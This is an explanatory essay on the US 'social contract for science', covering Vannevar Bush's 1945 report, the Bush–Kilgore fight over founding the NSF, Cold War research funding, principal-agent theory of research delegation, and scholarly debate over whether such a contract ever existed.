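# The social contract for science and its renegotiation after the Cold War

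## What the social contract for science means

The social contract for science is an unwritten understanding between the United States government and its scientists. After the Second World War, the government paid for university research and left scientists to run it, and in return the country expected security, better health and prosperity. Policy scholars named the contract later and still disagree about how well the idea describes what happened, but it has lasted. According to *No Longer Free of Strings* (Margonelli, 2025), the science policy scholar Elizabeth McNie had counted nearly a dozen proposals to reinvent the contract by 2007, all from the scientists' side.

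The usual wording of the social contract for science comes from the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks. In *The Research University* (1988), he described an exchange in which scientists received "an unusual degree of self-governance" and money "free of strings" in return for a promise of social benefits. Brooks was repeating a label that others had already given to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime research chief, argued for federal support of science in peacetime.

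One party to the bargain is the federal government. Congress votes the money, and agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hand it out, acting for taxpayers who have little direct say. The other party is usually called "science", though the bargain mainly concerned universities. Brooks thought they were the only institutions it seemed to cover explicitly, although some of their autonomy spread to other institutions. In the late 1980s universities employed little more than a tenth of the country's scientists and engineers and accounted for 9 percent of its spending on research and development, though they did more than half of its basic research.

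The government funded research and gave up the right to choose the problems or supervise the work closely. In return, scientists provided results that other people could read and use, and promised that the work was honest. Congress pays every year, but the benefits arrive years later, outside the laboratory, and in an amount nobody fixed beforehand, so it is hard to show whether scientists have kept their side of the bargain. *Beyond Basic and Applied* (Pielke and Byerly, 1998) captures the confidence behind the arrangement in its reference to practical benefits that "inevitably result".

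### Basic research and the linear model

Many governments measure their research spending using definitions from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a statistical handbook published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The manual defines basic research as work done mainly to understand the foundations of some phenomenon, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical goal. Experimental development uses existing knowledge from research and experience to make new or better products and processes.

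Basic research can still be directed toward practical problems. The OECD distinguishes "pure" basic research from "oriented" basic research, which a funder supports because it expects the knowledge to help with some present or future problem. Some work on saving energy is oriented in this sense, since funders support it to help reduce energy use, although the researcher has no device in mind.

Mission-directed research cuts across these categories because it is defined by who sets the goal. The funder picks a practical problem and pays for whatever research, basic or applied, looks likely to solve it. The philosopher Heather Douglas uses military research as the model case in *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model* (2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency steer contractors toward results that the armed forces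 can use. Douglas also describes a project on the ecology of military bases. The Defense Department stopped funding it when it no longer helped the department decide how to manage its land, although the science was still interesting. Under the postwar bargain, scientists would have decided whether to continue the project.

The linear model supplied the reason for taxpayers to fund research with no use in view. According to this model, basic research leads to applied research, then to products, and then to public benefit. Pielke and Byerly describe the underlying picture as a reservoir of knowledge that scientists fill and society draws on. In this picture, scientists need autonomy to keep the reservoir full but have no duty to apply the knowledge in it. In Brooks's account, Bush's report implied that a country with first-class university science would get new technology "almost automatically".

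The war had made this easy to believe. The atomic bomb seemed to show that the most esoteric physics could become a weapon within a few years, and universities got much of the credit. Yet, as Brooks points out, most of the wartime work was applied research that the government had aimed at winning the war. So the evidence for leaving scientists alone came largely from a period when the government was directing their work. Brooks also suspects that Bush and his co-authors neither believed nor intended the simple one-way picture that readers took from the report.

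Hardly anyone now defends the linear model as a description. The OECD warns that the order of its three categories implies no sequence, since development can feed back into basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product. Kratsios (2026), in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report from the White House science office, says the model was a simplification even in 1945 and has become increasingly inadequate since. The weaker claim that a country can need basic research without being able to count on it for any particular benefit holds up much better. Brooks thought that computers, jet aircraft and modern drugs all relied heavily on recent science, and that biotechnology grew out of decades of seemingly useless molecular biology.

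### Self-regulation and peer review

Self-regulation means that scientists police the quality and honesty of their own work without outside inspection. The theory behind it came from two physical chemists, Michael Polanyi in Manchester and James Bryant Conant at Harvard. *The Changing Temptations of Science*, another essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, traces the theory to the chemistry of the 1930s. Because scientists rely on one another's results, a false result tends to come to light when a colleague tries to repeat it or build on it, and that colleague has every reason to complain. The theory also assumed that money came from local sources, such as a department's own budget. The belief in self-policing survived after the war, even as money increasingly came from Washington.

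In peer review, experts judge other people's work in their field. Journals use it to choose papers, and funding agencies use it to choose proposals. At the NSF and NIH, individual experts and then panels assess the proposals, and only a small share are funded. Douglas argues that this process favors cautious projects and people who already have grants, and would prefer to screen out incompetent proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. Critics were making similar complaints in 1988, when Brooks found little evidence of consistent bias against young or lesser-known researchers and thought few critics, if any, had a convincing alternative.

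Peer review does not seem to have been part of the original social contract. The political scientist David Guston notes in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000) that just after the war there was no prominent consensus for using it to distribute federal money.

### The delegation problem

Guston has also given the clearest account of what the bargain was for. The abstract of Guston's *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996) begins, "The problem of science policy is the problem of delegation". The problem is how people who are not scientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided. Guston's *Between Politics and Science* (2000) analyzes this problem with tools from economics.

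In economics, a principal is someone who wants a job done but cannot do it, and an agent is whoever does it for them. A patient is a principal, for example, and the doctor is an agent. Members of Congress are principals to the scientists they pay, because they cannot run experiments themselves. In practice, voters delegate to Congress, Congress to agencies, and agencies to researchers, and at each step the principal relies on an agent for work it cannot do.

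The problem begins with researchers knowing more about their work than the people who fund it. In 1884 the geologist and explorer John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that the law could not directly control research, because researchers had to keep changing their work as they went. Shoppers who know nothing about farming can compare the prices of vegetables, but basic research has no market price, and its results may reach the public only through students or companies.

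Agents also have their own aims. Guston gives the example of "bootstrapping", in which a researcher holds back part of the money for one project to explore another idea. This may be good for science, but it is not what the funder paid for.

The funder's ignorance and the two sides' differing aims can together cause harm both before and after a grant is awarded. Before the award, the funder may choose the wrong recipient because it cannot judge the candidates, a problem called adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people keenest to buy health cover are often those who expect to be ill, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. A research agency faces a similar problem when it cannot tell the best scientist from the best writer of proposals. After the award, the problem is moral hazard, which is poor or dishonest work that the funder cannot see. An insured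 owner may burn down the building, and a funded researcher may invent data or just stray from the project the grant was meant to support.

Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, observe that the principal, here the funder, may also fail to deliver the resources it agreed to, a possibility that much of the literature leaves out. A scientist who plans ten years of work around yearly appropriations has to trust Congress to keep funding it.

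A government that pays for research therefore wants to know whether the work is honest and useful. According to Guston's reconstruction, the postwar government assumed that scientists would keep research honest by regulating themselves and that useful results would follow on their own, in line with the linear model. It built no inspectorate and offered no special rewards for results.

The alternatives to trusting scientists were not obviously better, even if such trust sounds naive. Closing the gap in knowledge can be very expensive, as Guston's chapter *Understanding the Social Contract for Science* (2000) argues, drawing on the economist Kenneth Arrow. That expense pushes principals toward simple contracts with little or no monitoring. Van der Meulen (1997), in *The Use of S&T Indicators in Science Policy*, adds that researchers' reports on themselves are unreliable without further incentives,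 and that monitoring is never complete. Some trust is therefore unavoidable, but funders can reduce the risk by asking scientists to judge one another, since scientists use each other's work and want it to be sound.

### When trust is cheaper than checking

A small calculation, the author's own illustration with made-up numbers, makes the choice clearer. Suppose a share p of projects is bad, and each bad project costs the funder an amount L. An audit costs c per project and detects a share d of the bad ones in time to avoid the loss.

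A funder who trusts everyone loses p × L per project on average. A funder who audits everyone pays c, and still loses (1 − d) × p × L on the bad projects that slip through. Trust is cheaper when

d × p × L < c

The left side is the loss that an audit prevents, and the right side is the price of the audit. Suppose L = 100, c = 5 and d = 1, which means audits catch every bad project. If 2 percent of projects are bad, the funder loses 200 per hundred projects without audits, but auditing them all would cost 500, so trust is cheaper. If 10 percent are bad, the funder loses 1,000 without audits, and spending 500 on audits prevents that loss. The two policies break even when 5 percent of projects are bad, or 10 percent if audits catch only half the bad projects.

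For basic research, this calculation favors trust, because outsiders who cannot follow the work will catch little and experts who can follow it are expensive. The researchers' own time also counts toward c and may be the larger part of it, since Kratsios reports that they often spend half their time on paperwork and administration. In these terms, self-regulation rests on the claim that p is small. The linear model implied something similar about usefulness, because if every sound result adds to the reservoir of knowledge, a project that leads to no application has not wasted the money.

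The weakness is that a funder who never audits has to take the scientists' word for p. One bad scandal can then change the funder's estimate far out of proportion to the harm the scandal did.

The value of p also changes while the funder decides. Braun and Guston summarize a game, published by van der Meulen in 1998, in which the funder either trusts or monitors and the researcher either complies or does not. The game has no stable outcome. If the funder trusts researchers, they are tempted to slack, which makes monitoring worthwhile. Once monitoring brings them back into line, it looks like a waste of money, and the funder is tempted to trust them again. Cooperation can last if both sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, and it helps if they agree on goals, value peer review, or have a funding agency to balance their interests. Competition among researchers can also make cooperation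 more stable.

### Chronology, 1945–2026

- 1945–1950. Bush's report goes to the president, and after five years of argument Congress creates the NSF.
- 1957 and the 1960s. The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Federal research money and universities both grow, though Brooks thought that people exaggerated Sputnik's part in this and pointed to the baby boom.
- Late 1960s and 1970s. Politicians ask what basic research does for military and social needs, and genetic research raises fears of new risks.
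- 1980. Congress passes the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own patents on inventions that came from federal money. By Douglas's account, private spending on science overtakes federal spending in the same year.
- 1980s. Congressional inquiries into faked research lead toward federal oversight of misconduct cases. Guston dates the end of the contract to this decade.
- 1990s. The Cold War ends, and with it the main justification for much research spending. Pielke and Byerly add tighter budgets and demands for accountability to the pressures on science. In 1999 the World Conference on Science calls for a new social contract.
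- 2000–2020. China becomes the rival that advocates of research funding most often name. Federal science funding has by now followed a generally upward trend since 1980, according to an analysis that Margonelli cites, whatever had become of the contract.
- 2025. The second Trump administration begins to cut or freeze billions of dollars in research money and to cancel grants, a campaign that Quinn (2026), in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More*, describes alongside the studies the administration has chosen to fund instead. Margonelli calls the contract "clearly defunct".
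- May to July 2026. The White House budget office proposes new rules for federal grants. By mid-July the administration has fired the National Science Board, the NSF's governing body, whose removal features in *Perspectives on Science's "Social Contract"* (2026), a collection from *Issues in Science and Technology*. On July 21 Kratsios delivers the White House report, which imitates Bush's down to the exchange of letters with the president.
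- November 2026. The NSF drops, for now, a plan to bring its own grantmaking into line with the budget office's proposal, as van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. The block on the budget office's rule rests on a continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

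## Bush, Kilgore and the founding of the National Science Foundation, 1944–1950

Before the Second World War, the federal government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to create a committee to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later the committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. After the war, the OSRD's choices about patents, which universities to fund and how far to trust scientists became the main points of dispute.

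### The wartime research office

OSRD bought research from universities and firms instead of doing it in government laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls this a radical move for its time. Scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers needed accountability, which had stalled earlier plans for large-scale federal support until the approach of war forced a settlement.

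A typical contract described a problem in general terms and required a final report by a set date, leaving the method to the contractor. Contracts were short, often about six months, and both sides understood that the office would extend them if the work went well. Many contractors began work on a letter of intent, weeks before signing a contract.

Scientists ran the work, but they did not choose their subjects freely. For weapons, civilian specialists worked out projects with military officers, a committee voted on them each week, and Bush made the final decision. For medicine, laboratories sent in proposals and more than thirty expert committees gave them letter grades, an early large-scale use of peer review. The work was mostly applied because Conant, one of Bush's senior colleagues at the office, thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

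To make the work worth taking on, the office also paid overhead as well as the direct expenses of research, which was new. The overhead rates were 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms. Its first patent clause gave the office the sole right to decide who would own an invention, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign because the government might then license their competitors to use inventions that had grown out of the companies' own earlier work. The office then wrote a second clause that gave the contractor first claim to the patent and the government a royalty-free license for military use. It still used the original clause for medical contracts and for the big university programs, such as radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

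By the middle of 1946, OSRD had spent over $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat put this at ten to a hundred times what the government had previously been investing in research. More than $330 million, about three-fifths of the total, went to nonprofit institutions, mainly universities, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Because the office put speed and quality ahead of cost and regional fairness, ten states received about 90 percent of the money. *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins 2020) lists MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia as the four largest contractors.

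People who ran OSRD wrote much of its history, and Gross and Sampat warn that these insiders had policies of their own to promote. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (2011) gives a less admiring account, arguing that the partnership between science and government disappointed even Bush because it expanded without control and civilian oversight failed. It attributes that failure to the same methods that had let Bush mobilize scientists so quickly.

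### Bush's report

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had been introducing bills for a federal science agency since 1942. Mazuzan, the National Science Foundation's historian, writes in his short history *The National Science Foundation* that Bush maneuvered to have Roosevelt request a report on postwar science, partly to counter Kilgore. Roosevelt asked four questions in a letter of November 17, 1944, and Bush answered them in July 1945 in *Science, the Endless Frontier*.

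- **How could the government publish wartime discoveries without endangering security?** Bush wanted a board of Army, Navy and civilian scientific members to decide what to release.
- **How could medical research continue?** Bush proposed grants to medical schools and universities, starting at no more than $5 million a year and rising to perhaps $20 million.
- **How could the government aid public and private research?** Bush proposed a new federal agency to fund basic research, along with clearer tax deductions and a stronger patent system for industry.
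- **How could the country find and train young scientists?** Bush recommended scholarships and fellowships, estimating that the war had cost the country about 150,000 science and technology graduates.

Bush's case for the new agency rested on basic research, which he called "the pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that the United States could no longer depend on Europe for it, and that universities could not meet the demand from their own funds. He also argued that nobody could predict the results of any one investigation, but that some fraction of them was statistically certain to prove useful. This is a reason to fund many projects even if most produce nothing useful, and it does not depend on the linear model.

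Elsewhere Bush came much closer to the linear model, tracing new products back to research "in the purest realms of science". Yet he also credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in a fraction of the usual time, and wrote that science could serve the nation only as "a member of a team". The last two passages support Brooks's suspicion that Bush never believed the simple version of the model.

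Bush wanted the government to pay for basic research without directing it. He credited broad scientific progress to "the free play of free intellects", with scientists following their curiosity and picking their own subjects. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz later attacked this passage, but Bush did not apply it to all government-funded research. He also wanted vigorous applied research in government and industry, and a civilian program of long-range military research.

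Bush set out the terms of support in five principles, the Five Fundamentals:

1. The agency needs stable funds over a period of years. Bush wanted it to be able to commit money for five years or longer.
2. Its members should be citizens with broad interests and an understanding of research, and their interest in the agency's work and ability to promote it should be the only grounds for selecting them.
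3. It should fund outside organizations and run no laboratories of its own.
4. The universities and institutes that receive the money must keep control of their own policies and staff, and of what they study and how.
5. It must answer to the president and Congress.

Bush accepted the usual audits and reports, with some adjustments for research. Politicians could therefore check how the money was spent but would leave scientists to judge the research. Many later writers identified these terms as the social contract for science, though others dispute that they were a contract.

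Bush's proposed agency, the National Research Foundation, would have about nine unpaid members. The president would appoint them, and they would choose the director. Bush planned a budget of $33.5 million in the first year and $122.5 million by the fifth. By comparison, colleges and universities had spent $31 million on research in 1940. Bush also wanted to relax the rules on conflicts of interest. Members could keep outside jobs as long as they took no pay from a profit-making institution that their part of the foundation was funding. A professor could therefore sit on the board while the professor's university received grants.

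### Kilgore's alternative

Kilgore was not a scientist, and he first took up science policy as a matter of national defense. His bills of 1942 and 1943 proposed an office that would fund research, train scientists and coordinate all federal and private research. Neither bill got out of committee. Bush sent Kilgore a 12-page letter about the second, complaining that it served military preparedness at the expense of science's primary aim of increasing human understanding.

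By 1945 Kilgore wanted a National Science Foundation with wider purposes than the agency Bush proposed. It would support applied as well as basic research, and the social as well as the natural sciences. It would spread its money across the country, and the public would own the patents on inventions it had paid for. The president would appoint the director. AEI, a Washington think tank, contrasts Bush's "support without control" with Kilgore's aim of steering science toward practical problems.

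Wartime experience gave Kilgore some good arguments. Public ownership of patents had been OSRD's first rule, and the office had produced its famous results by steering research toward practical goals. A system that sent 90 percent of the money to ten states was also hard to justify to taxpayers in the other thirty-eight, at least once the emergency had passed. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes the historian Jessica Wang, who says that many liberal and left-wing scientists favored presidential control. They wanted democratic politics to set the agency's goals, and distrusted both the military and Bush's scientific elite. Bush feared that politicians would use this control to decide which research got support.

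In July 1945 Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill that OSRD staff had drafted with Bush's guidance. Nobody had consulted Kilgore, who reportedly felt "double-crossed" and introduced a rival bill the following Monday.

### Truman's veto and Steelman's report

Two years later Congress passed S. 526, a bill along the lines Bush wanted. President Harry Truman vetoed it on August 6, 1947, writing in a memorandum that it showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes" (Truman Library, 1947).

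The bill gave the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would select a part-time executive committee of nine, which would normally appoint the director. Truman objected that the president had a constitutional duty to see that the laws were carried out, but could not hold a director responsible with "two layers of part time boards" between them. He also pointed out that most of the members would work for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants, so people would suspect favoritism however honest the members were. He wanted full-time officials to make the decisions with advice from scientists.

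These objections describe a delegation problem, in which the board was an agent that the president could hardly supervise. Bush answered that only scientists could judge which research was good. Under Truman's arrangement, officials could still take scientists' advice, but the public would have someone to blame for the result.

Truman was not opposed to basic research. Three weeks after the veto, his adviser John Steelman delivered *Science and Public Policy*, a study Truman had ordered in October 1946. According to Truman's statement on the study (Truman Library, 1947), Steelman put more emphasis on basic and medical research and suggested that by 1957 industry, universities and government should together spend at least 1 percent of national income on research and development. In the same statement, Truman again called for a National Science Foundation, this time with "recognized democratic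 controls".

### What Bush won and lost in 1950

Truman signed the National Science Foundation Act on May 10, 1950, aboard a train in Idaho. He said in his signing statement that the new law met his objections and that nobody had ever seriously disagreed about the objective (Truman Library, 1950). He was right about federal support for basic research, but Bush and Kilgore had disagreed about much more than administration.

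| Issue | What Bush wanted | The 1950 Act | Result for Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | The board appoints the director | The president appoints the director | Lost |
| Board | About nine part-time members in charge | 24 part-time members share decisions with the director | Partly won |
| Kind of research | Basic research in universities | Basic research | Won |
| Social sciences | Outside the plan | No mention by name, though "other sciences" could include them | Mostly won |
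| Geography | Money for the best science, with no formula | The agency should avoid "undue concentration" | Mostly won |
| Patents | Contractors usually keep them, at the agency's discretion | Vague wording that both sides could accept | Left open |
| Medical research | A division of the foundation | A division, which the first director never activated | Won on paper only |
| Military research | A division under civilian control | No such division among the four that the Act required | Lost |

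The law's vague clauses left many decisions to the people who ran the agency, and most of them shared Bush's views. Conant chaired the first board. The first director, Alan Waterman, had worked for Bush's wartime committee and then for the Office of Naval Research. Waterman's staff asked outside scientists to review proposals and made scientific merit the main test, so a few universities received the largest number of early awards. The president's budget office wanted the NSF to evaluate other agencies' research, as the law directed, but Waterman resisted, arguing that the law gave the NSF too little authority over those agencies.

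The five-year delay probably hurt Bush's plan more than any clause in the Act. The Navy opened its Office of Naval Research in 1946, the new Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear research, and the National Institutes of Health began building up medical grants. As OSRD closed, Time reported that the Navy had signed research contracts worth $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago. In September 1950, according to the National Science Foundation's *Important Historical Dates*, Truman approved the NSF's first budget, which totaled $225,000.

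That sum covered only the cost of setting up the foundation. For the following year the NSF asked for nearly $15 million, the most the law allowed, and received $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had planned for the first year. By Blevins's figures, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had accounted for 90 percent of the $1 billion federal research and development budget in 1949–50. The NSF's $3.5 million was less than half of 1 percent of their share.

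### The long-run effects of the wartime contracts

The places that OSRD funded benefited for decades. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat treat the wartime spending as a sudden shock to American invention and trace its effects with data on all of the nearly 8,000 inventions that the office funded, which led to about 3,000 patents. The contracts gave rise to clusters of technology firms and inventors around the country, with more high-tech start-ups and more jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently toward the technologies that OSRD had supported. Gross and Sampat think the local effects lasted because inventors and firms benefit from being near others in the same field, so early growth attracts more.

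The office had deliberately picked institutions that were already strong. Some of them would probably have done well anyway, so estimates of the contracts' effect need to exclude that advantage. If the estimates are right, they are good evidence that public research money can change an economy for a generation. They are weaker evidence for Bush's peacetime plan, because the government directed the work. They also strengthen Kilgore's case for spreading the money, because an early contract could give a region an advantage that lasted long after the contract ended.

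## Cold War funding in practice and the dispute over whether a contract existed

When the National Science Foundation opened, most federal money for university science already came from agencies with their own missions. Those agencies therefore largely determined whether scientists got the terms Bush had asked for.

### Who paid for university research

In the early 1950s most federal research money for nonprofit institutions came from agencies concerned with defense. Physics Today's *A Science Foundation report* puts the total at $341 million in fiscal year 1952, with the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplying more than four-fifths. By 1963 the health department had become the largest funder of university research, and its lead grew over the next five years, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for science and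 engineering to universities and colleges*.

| Source of federal research money | 1952 | 1963 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | over 50% | 26% | 17% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | about 35% | 8% | 7% |
| Health department or its predecessor | almost 6% | 40% | 44% |
| National Science Foundation | under 3%, with all other agencies | 13% | 13% |
| NASA, the space agency | not yet created | 7% | 9% |
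| Department of Agriculture | just under 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Total | $341 million | $830 million | $1,398 million |

The 1952 figures cover all nonprofit institutions, while the later ones cover only universities and colleges, so the table probably exaggerates the fall in the defense share. The decline is still clear in the 1960s. Between 1963 and 1968, the Defense Department's research funding for universities rose only from $218 million to $243 million, while the health department's nearly doubled.

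The popular picture of Cold War science as military science fits physics much better than biology or medicine. J. Howard McMillen, the NSF's acting program director for physics, collected figures for the year to June 1953 in *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53*. The federal government spent $17.1 million on unclassified basic research in university physics departments. The Atomic Energy Commission provided 55 percent of it, the Office of Naval Research 27 percent, the Air Force 7 percent, the Army 4 percent, and all other agencies combined 7 percent. Seventeen large departments received 72 percent of the money. Nearly two-thirds of the total went to nuclear physics, mainly because particle accelerators are expensive. Without the big accelerator programs, the total drops to $8.1 million and the large departments' share to 54 percent.

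### What Sputnik changed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and within a year the NSF's budget had risen from $40 million to $134 million, according to Columbia Magazine. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958 to train more scientists and engineers. NASA and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency were also founded that year, and the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) treats both as responses to Sputnik.

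Sputnik also changed which agencies paid for which research. According to Columbia Magazine, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force's scientific advisers saw that basic science now had other funding and began to direct more of their own money toward applied work. If so, the NSF became more important both because its budget grew and because other agencies had a reason to leave basic research to it.

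Federal funding for university research and the NIH budget were both growing before the launch. The National Science Foundation's *R&D expenditures at universities and colleges, by source of funds* shows federal money for university research rising from $138 million in 1953 to $229 million in 1957, or about 13 percent a year. Over the next four years it grew by about 22 percent a year, reaching $500 million. The economist Paula Stephan reports in *The Endless Frontier* (2015) that the NIH budget was $48 million in 1950, doubled by 1956, doubled again by 1958 and stood at about $400 million in 1960.

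These figures support Brooks's view that people exaggerated Sputnik's part in the boom. Sputnik accelerated an existing rise and helped keep it going until the late 1960s. By 1968 the federal government was paying for 73 percent of university research, up from 54 percent in 1953. The following year federal spending grew by only 2 percent.

### How much freedom scientists had

The NSF and the NIH came closest to Bush's terms. Both gave grants to support work that scientists had proposed, rather than contracts to buy research. By Stephan's account, the NIH at first approved at least 65 percent of proposals, and its average grant was about $9,000 and lasted roughly a year. By 1957 the average grant lasted more than three years. The NSF's biology and medicine division funded 62 percent of proposals in 1959 and always more than 80 percent of renewals. In the early days, scientists could have their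 own proposals reviewed and funded while sitting on an NSF panel. Researchers could also move money between budget categories after the award. Renewals at the NIH were so likely to succeed that investigators became reluctant to change subject.

Some military money came with almost as few conditions. Brooks recalled in a letter to *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Forum* (2000) that people praised Emanuel Piore, an early head of the Office of Naval Research, for persuading admirals to support university scientists "irrespective of the importance of that research to the Navy". Brooks also thought that when a public goal is popular, scientists may be tempted to stretch the definition of relevance to get money for their own hobbies.

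The government still made heavy demands on scientists' time. White (1950), in *Research and National Security*, observed that the people most in demand for applied projects were often those best prepared for fundamental research. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that for fifteen years American physicists had spent a large share of their working hours on work related to national security.

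Politics could also severely limit scientists' freedom as citizens, even when they could choose their own research problems. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* describes loyalty oaths, FBI investigations for security clearances, and visa denials that kept foreign scientists out and American scientists in. These disputes extended beyond secret work, as Guston records conflicts in the early 1950s over the loyalty of scientists with NIH and NSF grants.

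### Forman and Kevles on military money and physics

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had turned American physics toward the techniques and devices the armed services wanted, while physicists still believed they were choosing their own work. Decades later, historians were still arguing over what Forman called the "distorting" effects of this money, according to an essay in Berfrois.

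Part of Forman's evidence is the military share of academic physics funding, which he puts at 96 percent in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to *Physics in the 20th Century*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Kaiser 2020). These figures almost certainly count the Atomic Energy Commission as military. In McMillen's data for 1953, which leave out classified and applied work, the three armed services supply only 38 percent. The Commission was a civilian agency, but it built the country's nuclear weapons, so either way of counting is defensible.

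The rest of Forman's evidence comes from the research itself, especially in quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research asked Charles Townes, whose group had built the first maser, to organize a conference on technological uses of the new methods. The Office's scientists thought these methods were revolutionizing microwave technology. Townes was negotiating a contract with the Air Force around the same time. Forman's point is that the interests of the patrons and the physicists had grown together, so nobody had to force Townes to do anything.

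Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defense agencies were the principal patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957 but thought that physics flourished under them. High-energy particle physics grew despite having little direct military use, alongside highly military-relevant electronics. Physicists also gained influence over their patrons, and from 1951 they had access to the White House through a new Science Advisory Committee. Kevles also objected to the word "distortion" because it implies that physics had a true course from which it could be diverted.

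Deciding between these accounts requires knowing what physicists would have studied if someone else had funded them, which the figures from the time don't show. McMillen admitted that it was hard to compare the funding of each subject with what physicists wanted to study, but presumed that the two matched.

Later historians have mostly moved away from the question as Forman and Kevles posed it. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (2010), Hunter Heyck and David Kaiser conclude that the source and scale of funding did not determine what researchers found. Researchers on one military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Game theory, which researchers had developed to study war, became a tool of peace studies and evolutionary biology.

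These cases show that patrons did not control what researchers found. Forman's claim was that patrons influenced which questions researchers asked, and the evidence favors him, at least for physics. Fields that defense agencies cared about grew very large, and young physicists went where the jobs and equipment were. Kevles is more persuasive on whether this was a loss for physics, since particle physics did so well. Under the supposed contract, physicists could therefore have real freedom to choose projects while their patrons decided which parts of physics would grow.

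### Where the phrase came from

Neither Bush nor Steelman mentions a social contract. Guston finds two likely sources of the phrase in later scholarship, and thinks the social contract for science could have grown out of either or both. Don K. Price, a scholar of science policy, described a "new kind of federalism" in which the government worked through private institutions using grants and contracts, which were signed legal documents. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman wrote of a social contract among scientists, under which they held one another to the norms of their profession.

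The later phrase combines the exchange between government and researchers in Price's contracts with the self-policing in Zuckerman's, although the government was never a party to scientists' agreement with one another.

Brooks instead looked for the origin in practice, and thought the idea had evolved under Piore at the Office of Naval Research and then James Shannon at the NIH. The phrase became popular much later, in the last two decades of the century, according to *Beyond the Social Contract Myth*, a 2000 essay by the philosophers Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Guston dates the end of the arrangement to the same period, so people seem to have begun talking widely about the contract only as it was breaking down.

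### The case for a tacit contract

Brooks and Guston both think an unwritten understanding existed. Guston infers it from what Bush's and Steelman's reports have in common, despite their political differences. Bush and Steelman both assumed a partnership between the federal government and universities, the honesty of scientists, an easy passage from results to benefits, and a separation between science and politics. Steelman wrote that the government would have to place "a great reliance" on the scientific worker's intelligence, initiative and integrity.

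Shared assumptions in two reports do not amount to a contract, even a tacit one. A tacit contract needs two parties who know roughly what they owe each other and would treat certain acts as a breach. Good evidence of one would include officials declining to inspect research because they thought they had promised not to, or scientists accepting that they owed results in return for their freedom.

The record supports Brooks and Guston fairly well. The NSF and the NIH let scientists judge proposals and did little to check the honesty of the work. But the political scientist James Savage pointed out in the *Forum* that federal grants had always come with financial audits and that nearly every science agency had a mission, so money "free of strings" was never the general rule.

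The evidence that scientists felt an obligation is weak. Rustum Roy, a materials scientist at Pennsylvania State University, wrote in the same set of letters that in fifty years of watching academics write proposals, he had met very few who thought of a contract with society. When he asked them what they owed the public, they were bewildered and answered that they were doing good research. Albert Teich of the American Association for the Advancement of Science added that few people outside the scientific community, even among the members of Congress who approved the funding, had heard of any such contract.

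These are two insiders' impressions rather than survey results, but they suggest that any understanding was between agency officials and the leaders of science. Such an understanding is enough to explain how the NIH or the Office of Naval Research behaved, but it is hard to see how taxpayers could have agreed to it.

### The contract as a myth

Frodeman and Mitcham reject the idea of a social contract for science on two grounds. Their historical objection is that nobody ever made such an agreement, and that writers described the relationship as a contract only after the fact. Documents could settle this, and Frodeman and Mitcham are plainly right that there was no explicit agreement.

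The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette replied in the *Forum* that almost no theorist of the social contract thinks an explicit agreement is necessary. If one person behaves as a friend and another accepts the friendship, the second person has some obligation in return, even without a signed agreement. Her reply leaves open the possibility of a contract, but someone would still have to show that the government and scientists had accepted obligations in this way.

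Frodeman and Mitcham object on moral grounds that the language of contracts demeans both scientists and citizens. It treats them as separate groups with different goals, who owe each other nothing beyond the terms of the deal. They compare scientists with physicians. A patient whose life a doctor has saved owes more than the fee, and the doctor must leave home on Christmas morning if the patient gets worse. Contract language also leaves out scientists whom the government does not fund. It lets people debate whether tax money should pay for human cloning, but not whether cloning is good.

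Frodeman and Mitcham want to replace the contract with deliberation between scientists and citizens about the common good. Scientists would tell communities about research under consideration, let them help define its goals, and report the results where nonspecialists can read them.

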